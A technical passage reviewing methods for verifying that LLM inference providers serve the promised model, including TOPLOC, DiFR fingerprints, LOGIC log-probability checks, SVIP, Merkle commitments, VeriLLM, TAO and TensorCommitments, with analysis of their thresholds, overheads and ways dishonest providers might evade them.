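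Such a rate is too low to observe in any practical sample. The method therefore fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest honest errors and extrapolates to a threshold with a stated error rate. The extrapolation assumes that rows remain independent even for very rare errors. The paper says it hasn't established this, but the assumption can be tested.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of a language model, had the same problem as TOPLOC because it also observed no false positives. It calculated an upper bound on the false positive rate for each of three base models, then used the highest. Separate bounds matter because one model can be much noisier than another.

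### Averaging many tokens

Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for using a single threshold for all models, which they consider too loose to detect small changes such as quantisation (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits). In their own method, published in November 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, the verifier calibrates for each model. When they applied this calibration to TOPLOC's fingerprints, these also detected quantisation, so much of TOPLOC's weakness lies in its threshold rather than its fingerprints.

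Token-DiFR, the paper's main score, doesn't use a fingerprint. The provider and verifier sample with the same random seed, so they should nearly always pick the same token, which then scores 0. When they pick different tokens, the verifier adds the random numbers generated from that seed to the model's logits for both tokens, and the score is the gap between the two totals.

The verifier calibrates these scores much as it does activation fingerprints. It collects outputs from setups it trusts, scores every token against its own replay, clips the extreme scores, and averages the rest in batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens. It then looks for a threshold on the batch average that separates honest from dishonest batches. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the result at false positive rates of up to 1%.

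They chose the clipping levels and fitted their detectors on half of the tokens, then measured performance on the other half. This avoids testing a threshold on the data used to set it. The separation is imperfect because they split the data by token, not by answer, so two neighbouring tokens from the same answer, with the same errors in their KV cache, can end up in different halves.

Clipping limits how much a rare outlier can raise a batch's average score. On Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of tokens from an honest run score at most 0.12, but about one in 100,000 scores more than 4.28. One such token in a batch of 300 would raise the average by 0.014. Storing the KV cache in fp8 produces an average of about 0.01, so a single outlier could make an honest batch score higher than one run with a compressed cache. Clipping the outlier's score to 0.12 reduces its contribution to 0.0004.

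Karvonen and colleagues report that a well-chosen clipping level can cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given accuracy by more than a factor of five. The best level depends on what the verifier is trying to detect. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores works well for quantisation, which shifts the scores of many tokens slightly. A rare sampling bug shows up only in a few tokens with extreme scores, and clipping at the 99.9th percentile would remove that evidence, so they recommend the 99.999th percentile for such bugs.

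Averaging reduces random noise, and four times as many independent tokens halve the noise in the average. But averaging does not reduce a consistent difference between two setups. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes variation within one implementation from disagreement between two implementations that are each deterministic. With enough tokens, a verifier will detect this disagreement, however small, and may mistake an honest provider with different software for a cheat.

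Karvonen and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When they scored tokens only by the probability the verifier's model assigned to them, consistent differences between GPU setups led their classifiers to flag some harmless configurations slightly more often than chance.

This happened because each provider they tested used only one setup, even though their honest baseline was a pool of several. The reference was vLLM on a single H200, a newer NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The pool added four H200s with tensor parallelism, a single A100, four A100s, and a single H200 running HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM. The verifier treats any score within the range of the whole pool as honest. It also ignores scores lower than the pool's average, so that a provider isn't penalised for having a setup that matches the verifier's.

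### When honest setups disagree

Pooling makes little difference for Llama 3.1 8B and the similar-sized Qwen3-8B. The five setups produce nearly the same scores, and the verifier can still detect the same changes.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with expert routing, behaves very differently. The table shows Karvonen and colleagues' measurements when the verifier replayed each run with vLLM on an H200. The last two rows show substitutions for comparison.

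| Provider's setup | Tokens that match | Mean score | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| One H200, HuggingFace | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| fp8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 |

The honest HuggingFace run has a worse mean score than a model with its weights quantized to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the expert routing or the software causes the discrepancy. The mean scores leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded. These tokens made up 1.1% of the 4-bit run and 0.2% of the HuggingFace run, which probably helps the detectors tell the two apart.

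They left the HuggingFace runs out of their main pool because they decided that a difference comparable to an fp8 KV cache is too large to count as noise. That rule is defensible, but they applied it unevenly. They kept the single A100 in the pool, although it equals the fp8 cache on mean score and exceeds it at the 99.9th percentile.

The wider the pool, the less the verifier can detect:

- With the single H200 alone as the honest baseline, a few thousand tokens are enough to detect even a change of sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.
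- With all the vLLM setups in the pool, the verifier can no longer detect that change reliably at a false positive rate of 1%, though it still detects an fp8 KV cache.
- With HuggingFace added, the fp8 cache also becomes hard to distinguish from honest runs. The verifier still detects 4-bit weights and a wrong random seed.

Pooling setups can also obscure which honest providers are falsely accused. Suppose a pool contains four setups in equal shares, and 1% of all honest batches fail. If every failure comes from one setup, 4% of the honest batches from that setup fail. Providers usually keep their hardware for years, so the same honest company would be accused repeatedly. The verifier could prevent this by setting the threshold for the noisiest setup, as *The Shape of Ownership* does with its worst base model, but it would then miss more substitutions by providers on the other setups.

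For practical use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest dropping the pool. The verifier keeps one reference setup, makes a small change it is willing to tolerate, such as an fp8 KV cache or a temperature of 1.1, and measures the resulting scores. It flags any provider whose scores are higher than these. This is much less work than collecting honest runs from every GPU and engine a provider might use.

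The threshold then reflects a choice about which differences are acceptable, rather than an estimate of how noisy honest providers are. If the threshold is based on an fp8 KV cache, a provider can compress its cache to 8 bits without telling users and still pass. An honest provider that serves Qwen3-30B-A3B with HuggingFace's software would probably fail. Karvonen and colleagues accept this because implementations can behave differently, and they think users should decide which differences matter to them. That seems reasonable if the provider knows the standard in advance, but it means a failed check is evidence of a different setup, not necessarily of cheating.

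## Fingerprints from random projections, log-probabilities and trained labels

TOPLOC keeps 128 entries from each group of 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed alongside Token-DiFR, instead keeps a few weighted sums, each taken over all entries of the hidden state.

### Random projections

The provider and the verifier generate the same matrix P from a shared random seed. P has one column for each of the D entries in the hidden state but only *k* rows. Karvonen and colleagues tested values of *k* ranging from 1 to 64. The rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

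For each token it records, the provider multiplies its hidden state *a* by P and stores the *k* numbers P*a*. The verifier replays the text, multiplies its own hidden state *â* by P, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two results as the score. With *k* = 8, the projection adds only 32,768 multiplications per token to the billions Llama 3.1 8B already performs.

For example, let D be 4 and *k* be 2, with the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the verifier's hidden state is (4, −2, 1, 3), the first number is (4 − 2 + 1 + 3)/2 = 3 and the second is (4 + 2 + 1 − 3)/2 = 2. Here is how three providers would compare:

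| Provider's hidden state | Fingerprint | Distance between hidden states | Distance between fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.1, −2, 1, 2.9) | (3, 2.1) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| (5, −2, 2, 2) | (3.5, 3.5) | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| (5, −2, 0, 3) | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 0 |

The first provider is honest, with a little noise, and the second ran a different model. The third provider's hidden state is also wrong. Its first entry is 1 too high and its third entry is 1 too low, but both rows give those two entries equal weight, so the errors cancel.

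TOPLOC has to avoid small entries because their exponents are unreliable. Activation-DiFR can include them because it measures absolute differences, so an entry of 0.01 that comes out as 0.02 changes each sum by at most 0.01.

Cancellation like the third provider's is unlikely when P is random. The score depends only on the difference *x* = *a* − *â*, since P*a* − P*â* = P*x*. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which dates from 1984, shows that a random projection roughly preserves the length of such a difference. On average the squared length of P*x* is *k*/D times that of *x*, so multiplying it by D/*k* gives an estimate of the true squared distance. In a standard form of the lemma, for any fixed *x* and any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that this estimate is off by more than a fraction ε is at most

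2 exp(−*k*(ε²/4 − ε³/6)).

Some projection therefore preserves all the squared distances among *n* vectors to within ε if *k* is at least 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). Neither formula depends on D, so a wider model doesn't need a longer fingerprint.

The guarantee is weak for fingerprints this short. The formula requires 128 rows to put the estimate within 50% of the true squared distance 99% of the time, twice as many as in Karvonen and colleagues' largest fingerprint. At *k* = 8, its bound on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. But the bound is pessimistic, and the typical error in the distance at *k* = 8 is about 25%. That is accurate enough if a substitution moves the hidden state several times as far as the noise in honest inference does, and averaging over tokens reduces the error further. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens.

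### If the provider knows the matrix

The lemma assumes that the difference *x* doesn't depend on P. But the provider needs P to make the record, so it could in principle choose errors that leave the fingerprint unchanged. With *k* = 8 on Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state can change in 4,088 of 4,096 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint, as it did for the third provider in the table.

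A cheating provider therefore has to match only 8 numbers per token instead of 4,096. It could train a small network to predict them from a cheaper model's hidden states, and since it has the promised weights, it can generate as much training data as it likes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider running a degraded model would have to run the correct one too, which would cancel the savings. This holds only if P*a* can't be approximated with less computation, and they don't test a provider that uses its knowledge of P to try this. The attack may well be hard, because the predictions would have to be about as close to the correct values as an honest provider's results on another GPU.

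Changing the seed, and therefore the projection matrix, for every request would make fingerprints harder to forge. A network trained for one matrix would be useless for the next, and one that worked for every matrix would have to predict the whole hidden state. The verifier could also withhold the seed until it has the answer. The provider would then have to commit to its full hidden states and store them until the seed arrived, which would take about 4 MB for a 500-token answer.

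### Bytes per token on matched and mismatched GPUs

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much data each scheme needs to detect an fp8 KV cache. They gave the verifier 32 tokens and varied how many of those tokens had a fingerprint and how many values each fingerprint contained. The table gives the smallest record, in bytes per token, that reached a given AUC at false positive rates of up to 1%.

| Model and GPUs | AUC | TOPLOC | Activation-DiFR |
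|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on H200 | 0.999 | 0.625 | 0.312 |
| | 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, served and checked on H200 | 0.999 | 0.562 | 0.281 |
| | 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, served on A100 and checked on H200 | 0.999 | 32 | 7.25 |
| | 0.9999 | 54 | 30 |

These figures count one byte for each stored number, whereas TOPLOC's actual format uses two, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute sizes. Activation-DiFR needs half as much data as TOPLOC on matched GPUs and less than a quarter as much in the mismatched case at an AUC of 0.999. By the same count, TOPLOC's standard record costs 4 bytes per token, well short of the 32 it would need there. (The comparison isn't exact, because the standard record picks its entries from the whole group and not token by token.)

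On matched GPUs, the Qwen model is as easy to check as the Llama model, so the model alone doesn't explain the high overhead. Switching the provider to an A100 raises the overhead of reaching an AUC of 0.999 by 26-fold for Activation-DiFR and 57-fold for TOPLOC. Nearly any disturbance stands out on matching H200s, but an honest provider's A100 adds about as much noise as an fp8 cache, as its Token-DiFR scores showed. The verifier then has to detect a small increase in that noise.

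Small increases take a lot of data to detect because the noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of measurements. Needing 26 times as many measurements therefore corresponds to a gap about one-fifth as large.

Having only 32 tokens also limits how many independent measurements the verifier can make. Of the sizes that Karvonen and colleagues tried, only storing 8 numbers for each of 29 of the 32 tokens gives 7.25 bytes per token. To do much better, the provider has to store more numbers per token. This helps less than using more tokens, because the extra numbers measure the distance between two hidden states more precisely but don't reduce how much honest distances vary from token to token. Raising the AUC from 0.999 to 0.9999 therefore quadruples the bytes per token that Activation-DiFR needs on mismatched GPUs, but adds only a third on matched ones.

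Expert routing may contribute to the noise. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which changes the token's hidden state far more than the rounding error alone would.

Setups differ consistently enough to identify each one. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the inference engine, attention kernel and hardware from a model's answers to crafted prompts. At temperature 0, it made no mistakes in tests with four engines, six attention mechanisms and three hardware devices. Cankaya found that almost all the factors that determine the exact output stay fixed while a server runs; the exception is batch size. Checking each provider on a matching GPU may therefore work better than asking for longer fingerprints. The verifier would have to confirm which GPU the provider uses,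 though, because a provider could claim noisier hardware to get a looser threshold.

### Log-probabilities

A record can also come from the model's output probabilities. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes such a scheme from inference.net, a company whose network of up to 10,000 GPUs is open to any GPU owner. The figures below are the company's own, from a blog post that announced a paper as "coming soon".

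For every generated token, the provider stores the 20 most likely next tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities, rounded to the nearest 0.001. After compression, this takes 25–31 bytes per token, three to four times as much as TOPLOC's record. Many engines already return log-probabilities through their standard interface, so providers using them don't have to modify their software.

The verifier picks 10 positions at random in the generated text and recomputes the top 20 tokens at each. It keeps the tokens that appear in both its list and the provider's, typically 10 to 20 per position, and pools their log-probabilities into one set for the provider and one for itself. It compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a *p*-value. LOGIC accepts the provider if *p* is at least 0.95.

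A threshold of 0.95 for *p* works here because the two samples aren't independent. Both sides compute probabilities for the same tokens in the same contexts, so an honest provider's numbers nearly coincide with the verifier's and *p* is close to 1. If the samples were independent draws from the same distribution, *p* would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the test would reject 95% of honest providers. With 150 numbers on each side, a threshold of 0.95 allows the cumulative distributions to differ by up to about 6 percentage points.

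Pooling also ignores which token each probability belongs to, so a provider could shuffle its values among the tokens without changing *p*. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching values, which would reveal the shuffling.

In tests with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, honest providers on an H100 and an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999. A provider that substituted the 1-billion-parameter version scored about 0.006, and one that quantised the model to fp8 scored about 0.150. The fp8 result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so LOGIC can catch it only if honest providers stay very close to 1. Tests on two GPUs and one small model without expert routing are weak evidence that honest scores will always stay that high, given how noisy Karvonen and colleagues found Qwen3-30B-A3B to be. The tests also used 10 log-probabilities at each of 40 positions, whereas the stated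 payload assumes 20 log-probabilities per token and the stated checking time of 0.98 seconds assumes 10 positions.

Singh calls the 10 single-token recomputations "negligible" compared with generating the text. But each one requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the verifier must compute first. The last of 10 random positions is, on average, about 91% of the way through the answer, so the verifier does most of a full replay.

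TOPLOC checks decode as well as prefill. In Ong and colleagues' tests, 16 of the 17 records for each answer came from decode. Singh mistakenly argues, as the main objection to TOPLOC, that it checks only the prefill, which would let a provider process the prompt with the promised model and generate the answer with a cheaper one.

### Trained labels and a rotating secret

Activation-DiFR and LOGIC both need a verifier that can run the promised model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme for customers who can't. A trusted platform trains small networks in advance to recognise the model's hidden states. The customer runs some of these networks, which takes about 1.4 GB of memory, and each check takes less than 0.01 seconds.

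In the simplest version, the provider runs the prompt through the model, and one of the small networks compresses the last layer's hidden states into a vector of about 4 KB. The customer feeds this vector into another network, which predicts a label, such as a list of which words the prompt contains. The customer also computes the correct label directly from the prompt and accepts the provider if the two labels match. Because the platform trains the networks only on the promised model's hidden states, another model's states should lead to a wrong prediction.

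A provider that can compute the label can easily defeat this version by searching for a vector that produces the right label, without running a language model. In Sun and colleagues' test, this worked 99.90% of the time.

The researchers therefore made the label depend on a secret as well as the prompt. The platform gives the customer the secret, which is 48 random bits, and gives the provider only an embedding of it, a vector that another network computes. The provider's network needs this embedding to produce a valid record, but the embedding alone isn't supposed to reveal the correct label. The label is now a list of 128 numbers, and the customer accepts a prediction that is close enough to it. Sun and colleagues set this tolerance so that about 5% of honest answers would fail.

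They tested five promised models, with 13 to 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts. The check wrongly rejected between 3.02% and 4.41% of honest answers, with an average of 3.49%. It wrongly accepted at most 2.44% of answers from six smaller models. (They call the first rate "false negatives" and the second "false positives", the reverse of this report's usage.) When Llama-2-13B was the promised model, the check also accepted 1.97% of random vectors from a provider that ran no model, about the same rate as for the smaller models.

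Checking more prompts reduces these errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, Sun and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over 30 prompts would wrongly reject an honest provider with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Their normal approximation is inaccurate for events this rare, and an exact calculation gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Both probabilities are negligible, but they hold only if failures on different prompts are independent, which may not be true for a provider whose hardware differs from the platform's.

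The substitutes had at most 7 billion parameters, so they were much easier to detect than an fp8 KV cache. SVIP also checks hidden states only for the prompt, which Sun and colleagues cut to 48 tokens in their experiments. A provider could run the prompt through the promised model and generate the answer with a smaller one, so Singh's objection to TOPLOC also applies to SVIP.

Ong and colleagues also object that SVIP needs a trusted third party to retrain its networks, and that a provider can obtain secrets by signing up as a customer. Sun and colleagues accept that SVIP needs the third party, which they compare to the certificate authorities that websites rely on.

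They also tested the second attack. A provider that signs up as a customer learns only that customer's secrets, but it can pair each one with its embedding. With enough pairs, it can train a network to recover other customers' secrets from their embeddings. The attack recovered nothing with 10,000 pairs, 12% to 40% of unseen secrets with 200,000, depending on the model, and 60% to 92% with a million.

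After 400 to 800 prompts under the same secret, a provider could also train an adapter that makes a smaller model's hidden states pass verification at least half the time. Sun and colleagues therefore replace each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retrain all the networks after 200,000 secrets. The retraining takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

These limits slow the attack but don't stop it. Sun and colleagues treat the protocol as secure while the recovery rate stays below 50%, but a provider that can recover 40% of its customers' secrets can cheat those customers freely. The test also counts a recovery only if all 48 bits are right, although a nearly correct secret might give a label close enough to pass. Ong and colleagues' objection still holds, though the attack takes far more than one fake account.

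### Looking below the last layer

Activation-DiFR and SVIP, like TOPLOC, use the last layer's hidden states. *TensorCommitments* (2026) argues that checking that layer misses changes whose effects have mostly faded by then, such as noise in early layers, small edits to the weights, or a prompt with one name swapped for another. In its scheme, the provider commits to hidden states throughout the model, and the verifier recomputes selected blocks of layers instead of the whole model. The paper reports roughly the same accuracy as TOPLOC on the substitutions that TOPLOC's developers tested, but 12% better detection of injected noise and 48% better detection of altered prompts.

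A change that leaves the last hidden state intact also leaves the next token's probabilities intact. If a customer cares only about the text, checking the earlier layers therefore helps only with changes that alter the last hidden state by less than the tolerance. A customer who wants proof that the provider ran the promised computation has more reason to check those layers.

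## Committing to activations before the verifier chooses what to check

A spot check is worth little if the provider knows in advance what the verifier will check. For example, if the provider knows that the verifier will check only the hidden states of tokens 40 and 310 in a 500-token answer, it can supply correct states for those two tokens and invent the other 498. The same problem arises when the verifier samples whole answers, layers or single entries of a vector. The provider therefore has to commit to all its values before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

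Neither TOPLOC's record nor Activation-DiFR's fixes them. Sending every hidden state along with the answer would, but that takes about 4 MB for 500 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, does the same job with a 32-byte digest:

1. The provider hashes the hidden state of every token with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. These digests are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single digest, the root, remains.
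3. It publishes the root with the answer.
4. The verifier now draws random positions and tells the provider which they are.
5. The provider opens those positions: it sends the hidden state at each one, plus the digests that connect it to the root.
6. The verifier recomputes the root from each opened state and rejects the answer if the result differs from the published root.
7. The verifier replays the text and compares the opened states with its own, allowing a tolerance.

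In a tree over eight tokens, opening token 3 requires its hidden state and three digests: one for token 4, one for tokens 1 and 2 together, and one for tokens 5 to 8. The verifier hashes the state and combines the result with each digest in turn until it reaches the root. For a 500-token answer, each opening contains nine digests, totaling 288 bytes, and the 8,192-byte state. Opening 20 positions takes about 170 KB.

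The hash check in step 6 can be exact because it covers only the provider's numbers. The comparison in step 7 stays approximate, so each side keeps its own numbers.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriSplit, the 2024 design whose exact hashes Ong and colleagues criticised, also used Merkle trees. Noise makes such a design fail if the verifier compares its own Merkle root with the provider's, but not if it compares opened values.

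### How many positions to open

If a fraction *f* of the positions is wrong and the verifier opens *s* positions at random, the probability that it finds no wrong position is (1 − *f*)^*s*. With 5% of positions wrong, that probability is 36% for 20 openings and 0.6% for 100.

| Wrong positions | Missed with 20 openings | With 100 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
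| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | under one in a billion |

To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the verifier needs about ln(1/δ)/*f* openings, which is roughly 90 for *f* = 5% and δ = 1%. (The formula treats the draws as independent. If the verifier draws 100 different positions from 500, of which 25 are wrong, it misses only 0.3% of the time.)

A provider that swaps the whole model changes the activations at nearly every position, so the verifier will detect it after a few openings. Small or local changes are harder to detect, partly because the verifier catches a wrong position only if its activations fall outside the tolerance. If half of the wrong positions in the 5% example fall within the tolerance, a verifier that opens 100 positions will miss the cheating 8% of the time.

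More openings also mean more false alarms. If an honest state falls outside the tolerance 1% of the time, 63% of honest answers will have at least one failure among 100 independent openings. The verifier could allow a few failures, but (1 − *f*)^*s* would no longer give the chance that a bad run passes. A rule that allows up to five failures in 100 would pass a run with 5% wrong positions about 62% of the time.

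As with LOGIC's random positions, sampling saves bandwidth but hardly any computation, because the replay has to run up to the last opened token.

### VeriLLM: checking the verifiers as well

VeriLLM, from September 2025, is a design for networks in which strangers' computers run a model together. Several of its authors work at the company Gradient. VeriLLM divides the model's layers among groups of computers. In each group, one computer acts as provider and others as verifiers. A scheduler assigns these roles and passes hidden states from one group to the next. Participants post their commitments on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can rewrite.

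While the text is being generated, each provider builds a Merkle tree over the entries of every hidden state that leaves its layers, and signs the root. The check comes later:

1. Each verifier receives the recorded states that entered its group's layers and runs those layers over the whole text in one prefill pass.
2. It posts the Merkle root of its own result for the last token.
3. The scheduler then sends it the provider's results. The verifier compares them at every token, within a tolerance, and posts a sealed verdict.
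4. A verifiable random function picks entries of the last token's hidden state.
5. The scheduler publishes the provider's values at those entries, the verifiers open theirs, and a program on the blockchain compares them.

A verifiable random function turns a secret key and an input into a number that nobody without the key can predict, and a proof that anyone can check. The scheduler holds the key, and the input includes the posted roots, so the audit positions can't be computed until the roots are posted.

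The random openings mainly test the verifiers. The replay already compares the provider's states at every token, but most providers are honest, so a verifier could skip the replay and approve everything. A verifier that does this has no hidden states of its own to commit to, and it receives the provider's states too late to copy them. It could still get them from an accomplice in the next group, because verifiers there receive the output of its group as their input.

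Wang and colleagues also describe a simpler but weaker source of randomness, the hash of all posted roots. The last party to post could try slightly different versions of its own data until the audit positions miss its errors. With 5% of entries wrong and 100 openings, that would take about 170 attempts on average. Wang and colleagues also bound the risk of a miss by (1 − *f*)^*s*, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are wrong and *s* is the number opened. This bound assumes that any mismatch fails the audit, but one version of their rule requires only that a certain share of the opened entries agree.

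They say verification takes about 1% of the compute that inference does. Their derivation sets this fraction equal to the prompt's share of the total text, which can't be right, because the verifier has to process the answer too. In their own test, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, that share would be 80%.

Their measurements are more useful. A request to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 1.37 seconds. The verifiers' prefill accounted for 33 milliseconds of that and the blockchain steps for 15, together 3.5%. Relaying and signing the hidden states took another 3.4%. They also give a figure of 0.78% of inference time, which is close to what they report for the cryptography alone. These figures measure delay rather than work, and because verifiers run in parallel, a second one doubles the GPU time spent on verification without adding delay. The comparison may also overstate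 prefill's advantage over decoding, since a GPU that decodes a single request is mostly idle. On a busy server the advantage is probably closer to the 3 to 5 times that Karvonen and colleagues report.

With the tolerances Wang and colleagues chose, the check wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. A rejected provider can therefore ask a larger group of verifiers for a second check, which works only if most verifiers in the network are honest.

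### TAO: narrowing a dispute to one operation

*TAO*, from October 2025, uses commitments without random openings. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots of the weights and the operation graph, along with error thresholds for each operation. The provider runs the model and posts a digest that covers these roots, the input and the output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.

A challenger who reruns the model and gets an output outside the thresholds can open a dispute:

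1. The provider divides the operations into *N* consecutive pieces and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
2. The challenger reruns the pieces and names the first one whose output is outside the thresholds. It thereby accepts all the earlier pieces, and so the inputs to this one.
3. The two repeat this with the named piece until it contains a single operation.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of operations in the model. Halving 2,048 operations repeatedly until one is left takes 11 rounds, and the four models in the tests, with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, needed 11 to 13. Dividing the operations into 12 or more pieces each round cut this to about three rounds for the one model tested that way.

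The provider can't avoid detection by changing its claims later, because its commitments fix the computation's inputs and output. In exact arithmetic, a wrong output means that at least one operation turned correct inputs into an incorrect result. If the check tolerates small numerical differences, a provider could instead spread the error over many operations so that each stays within the tolerance, though this attack never succeeded against TAO's tighter thresholds in its own tests.

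Judging the last operation requires a limit on honest rounding error. The IEEE standard for floating-point numbers guarantees that each basic operation is off by at most a fraction *u* of its result, where *u* is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. For a sum of *n* numbers the errors can add up to at most

γ × (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), with γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*).

For 4,096 terms with an average size of 1, this bound allows an error of 1.0. It assumes that every rounding error goes in the same direction. TAO's preferred version treats the errors as random, so they partly cancel, and replaces γ with approximately 4*u*√(*n* − 1). The resulting bound holds with probability at least 99.93% and allows an error of only 0.06 in the example.

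In the two models that use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. TAO therefore judges the operation in one of two ways. If the challenger finds an entry outside the theoretical bound, the provider must prove that its result lies within the bound or lose the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured thresholds. Anyone can check the theoretical bound, but the committee's vote is reliable only if most of its members are honest.

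An undisputed run took 0.3% longer on Qwen3-8B because TAO uses deterministic software settings. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem. These tests used fp32, which has far smaller rounding errors than bf16, and the language model predicted a single token.

### Checking without a replay

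VeriLLM and TAO need someone to rerun the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking whether the provider's intermediate values are consistent with each other. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the run, and the model's owner has already committed to the weights. The verifier picks a random value in the output and asks the provider to open it, along with all the values in the previous layer that feed into it and the weights that connect them. If three inputs of 2, −1 and 4 have weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.25, their weighted sum is 1, and the opened value must equal the layer's fixed function applied to 1. The verifier then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

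The verifier follows a path instead of testing scattered values because related models differ mostly in their late layers. A random check in an early layer would often pass even if the provider had swapped in a related model. Every path runs through the late layers and ends at a prompt that the provider can't change.

The hashes prove that the opened numbers are the ones the provider committed to, and that the weights are the promised ones. The verifier checks only a sample of the rest of the computation. A dishonest provider could change a single value in a layer of *N* and compute everything after it correctly. The final output may then be wrong, but only one check in the whole network would fail, and a random path reaches it with probability 1/*N*. For a layer of 4,096 values, the verifier would need about 19,000 paths for a 99% chance of detection, according to the sampling formula. Anchuri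 and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They claim security only against a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's values.

Their evidence for that claim is indirect. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model and found that the average difference rose from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last. This comparison measures how far the substitute's values are from those of an honest run, which the verifier never sees. The protocol instead tests whether the substitute's own values are consistent with the promised weights.

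On a 64-token input to Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit and the verifier needed 12.44 milliseconds to check one path, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof took over six minutes to produce. The scheme's proof is large, at about 3.4 MB, because it contains a full row of values for each of 192 intermediate results, plus the matching weights, and it reveals both to the verifier.

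*TensorCommitments*, from February 2026, replaces the hashes with polynomials. As in TOPLOC, the provider fits a polynomial P through its numbers, but here the commitment is binding. The method relies on the fact that P(*x*) − *y* is divisible by *x* − *a* exactly when P(*a*) = *y*. The earlier toy polynomial, 22*x*² + 19*x* modulo 31, has the value 7 at *x* = 6, and indeed

P(*x*) − 7 = (*x* − 6)(22*x* + 27) modulo 31.

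To open position 6, the provider sends the value 7 and a short commitment to the quotient, 22*x* + 27. The verifier tests the equation at one secret point. At *x* = 10, for example, both sides equal 27. A trusted party chooses the point during setup and publishes it only in encrypted form, which the verifier can still use for the test. Anyone who learned the point could forge openings, so the trusted party has to destroy it. The actual scheme uses polynomials in several variables, one for each dimension of the data, because these are much faster to fit.

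An opening proves which number the provider committed to but, as the paper acknowledges, not how the provider got it. To check that, the verifier recomputes selected entries from their committed inputs and the public weights, and accepts differences within a tolerance. It chooses the layers after the provider has published the root. The paper's method favours layers where errors are likely to change the output most, but it also picks some at random, because a provider could otherwise cheat undetected in layers the verifier never picks.

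If the verifier selects a faulty layer with probability *p* and checks *k* entries there, of which a fraction *f* is wrong, it catches the fault with probability *p* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*). For *p* = 25%, *f* = 5% and *k* = 100, that is just under 25%. Checking more entries in the same layer would hardly help, so to improve its chances the verifier has to cover more layers or check more answers. If the provider keeps cheating in the same way, checking 17 answers independently brings the chance of missing it every time below 1%.

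On a Llama-2-13B inference run that took 10.165 seconds, the provider spent an additional 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the inference time), and the verifier spent 12 milliseconds (0.12%) without a GPU. The provider's overhead was also below 1% for three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

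## Which substitutions are caught

In published tests, fingerprints have caught every provider that served an unrelated model, and they also catch quantised models if the verifier sets its threshold carefully. There is much less evidence about small changes such as light fine-tuning, even though these can alter a model's behaviour more than quantisation does.

### A different model

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on four models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. One model wrote the answers and records, and another replayed the answers as if it were the promised model. Even in the record that came closest to passing, 125 of the 128 exponents differed, above the threshold of 38. A record of random numbers would score about the same, because roughly one exponent in 256 matches by chance.

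The two Llama models come from the same developer and release, but they never matched on a single exponent. The positions in the hidden state that become large differ between training runs, so two models that write similar text can have completely different hidden states.

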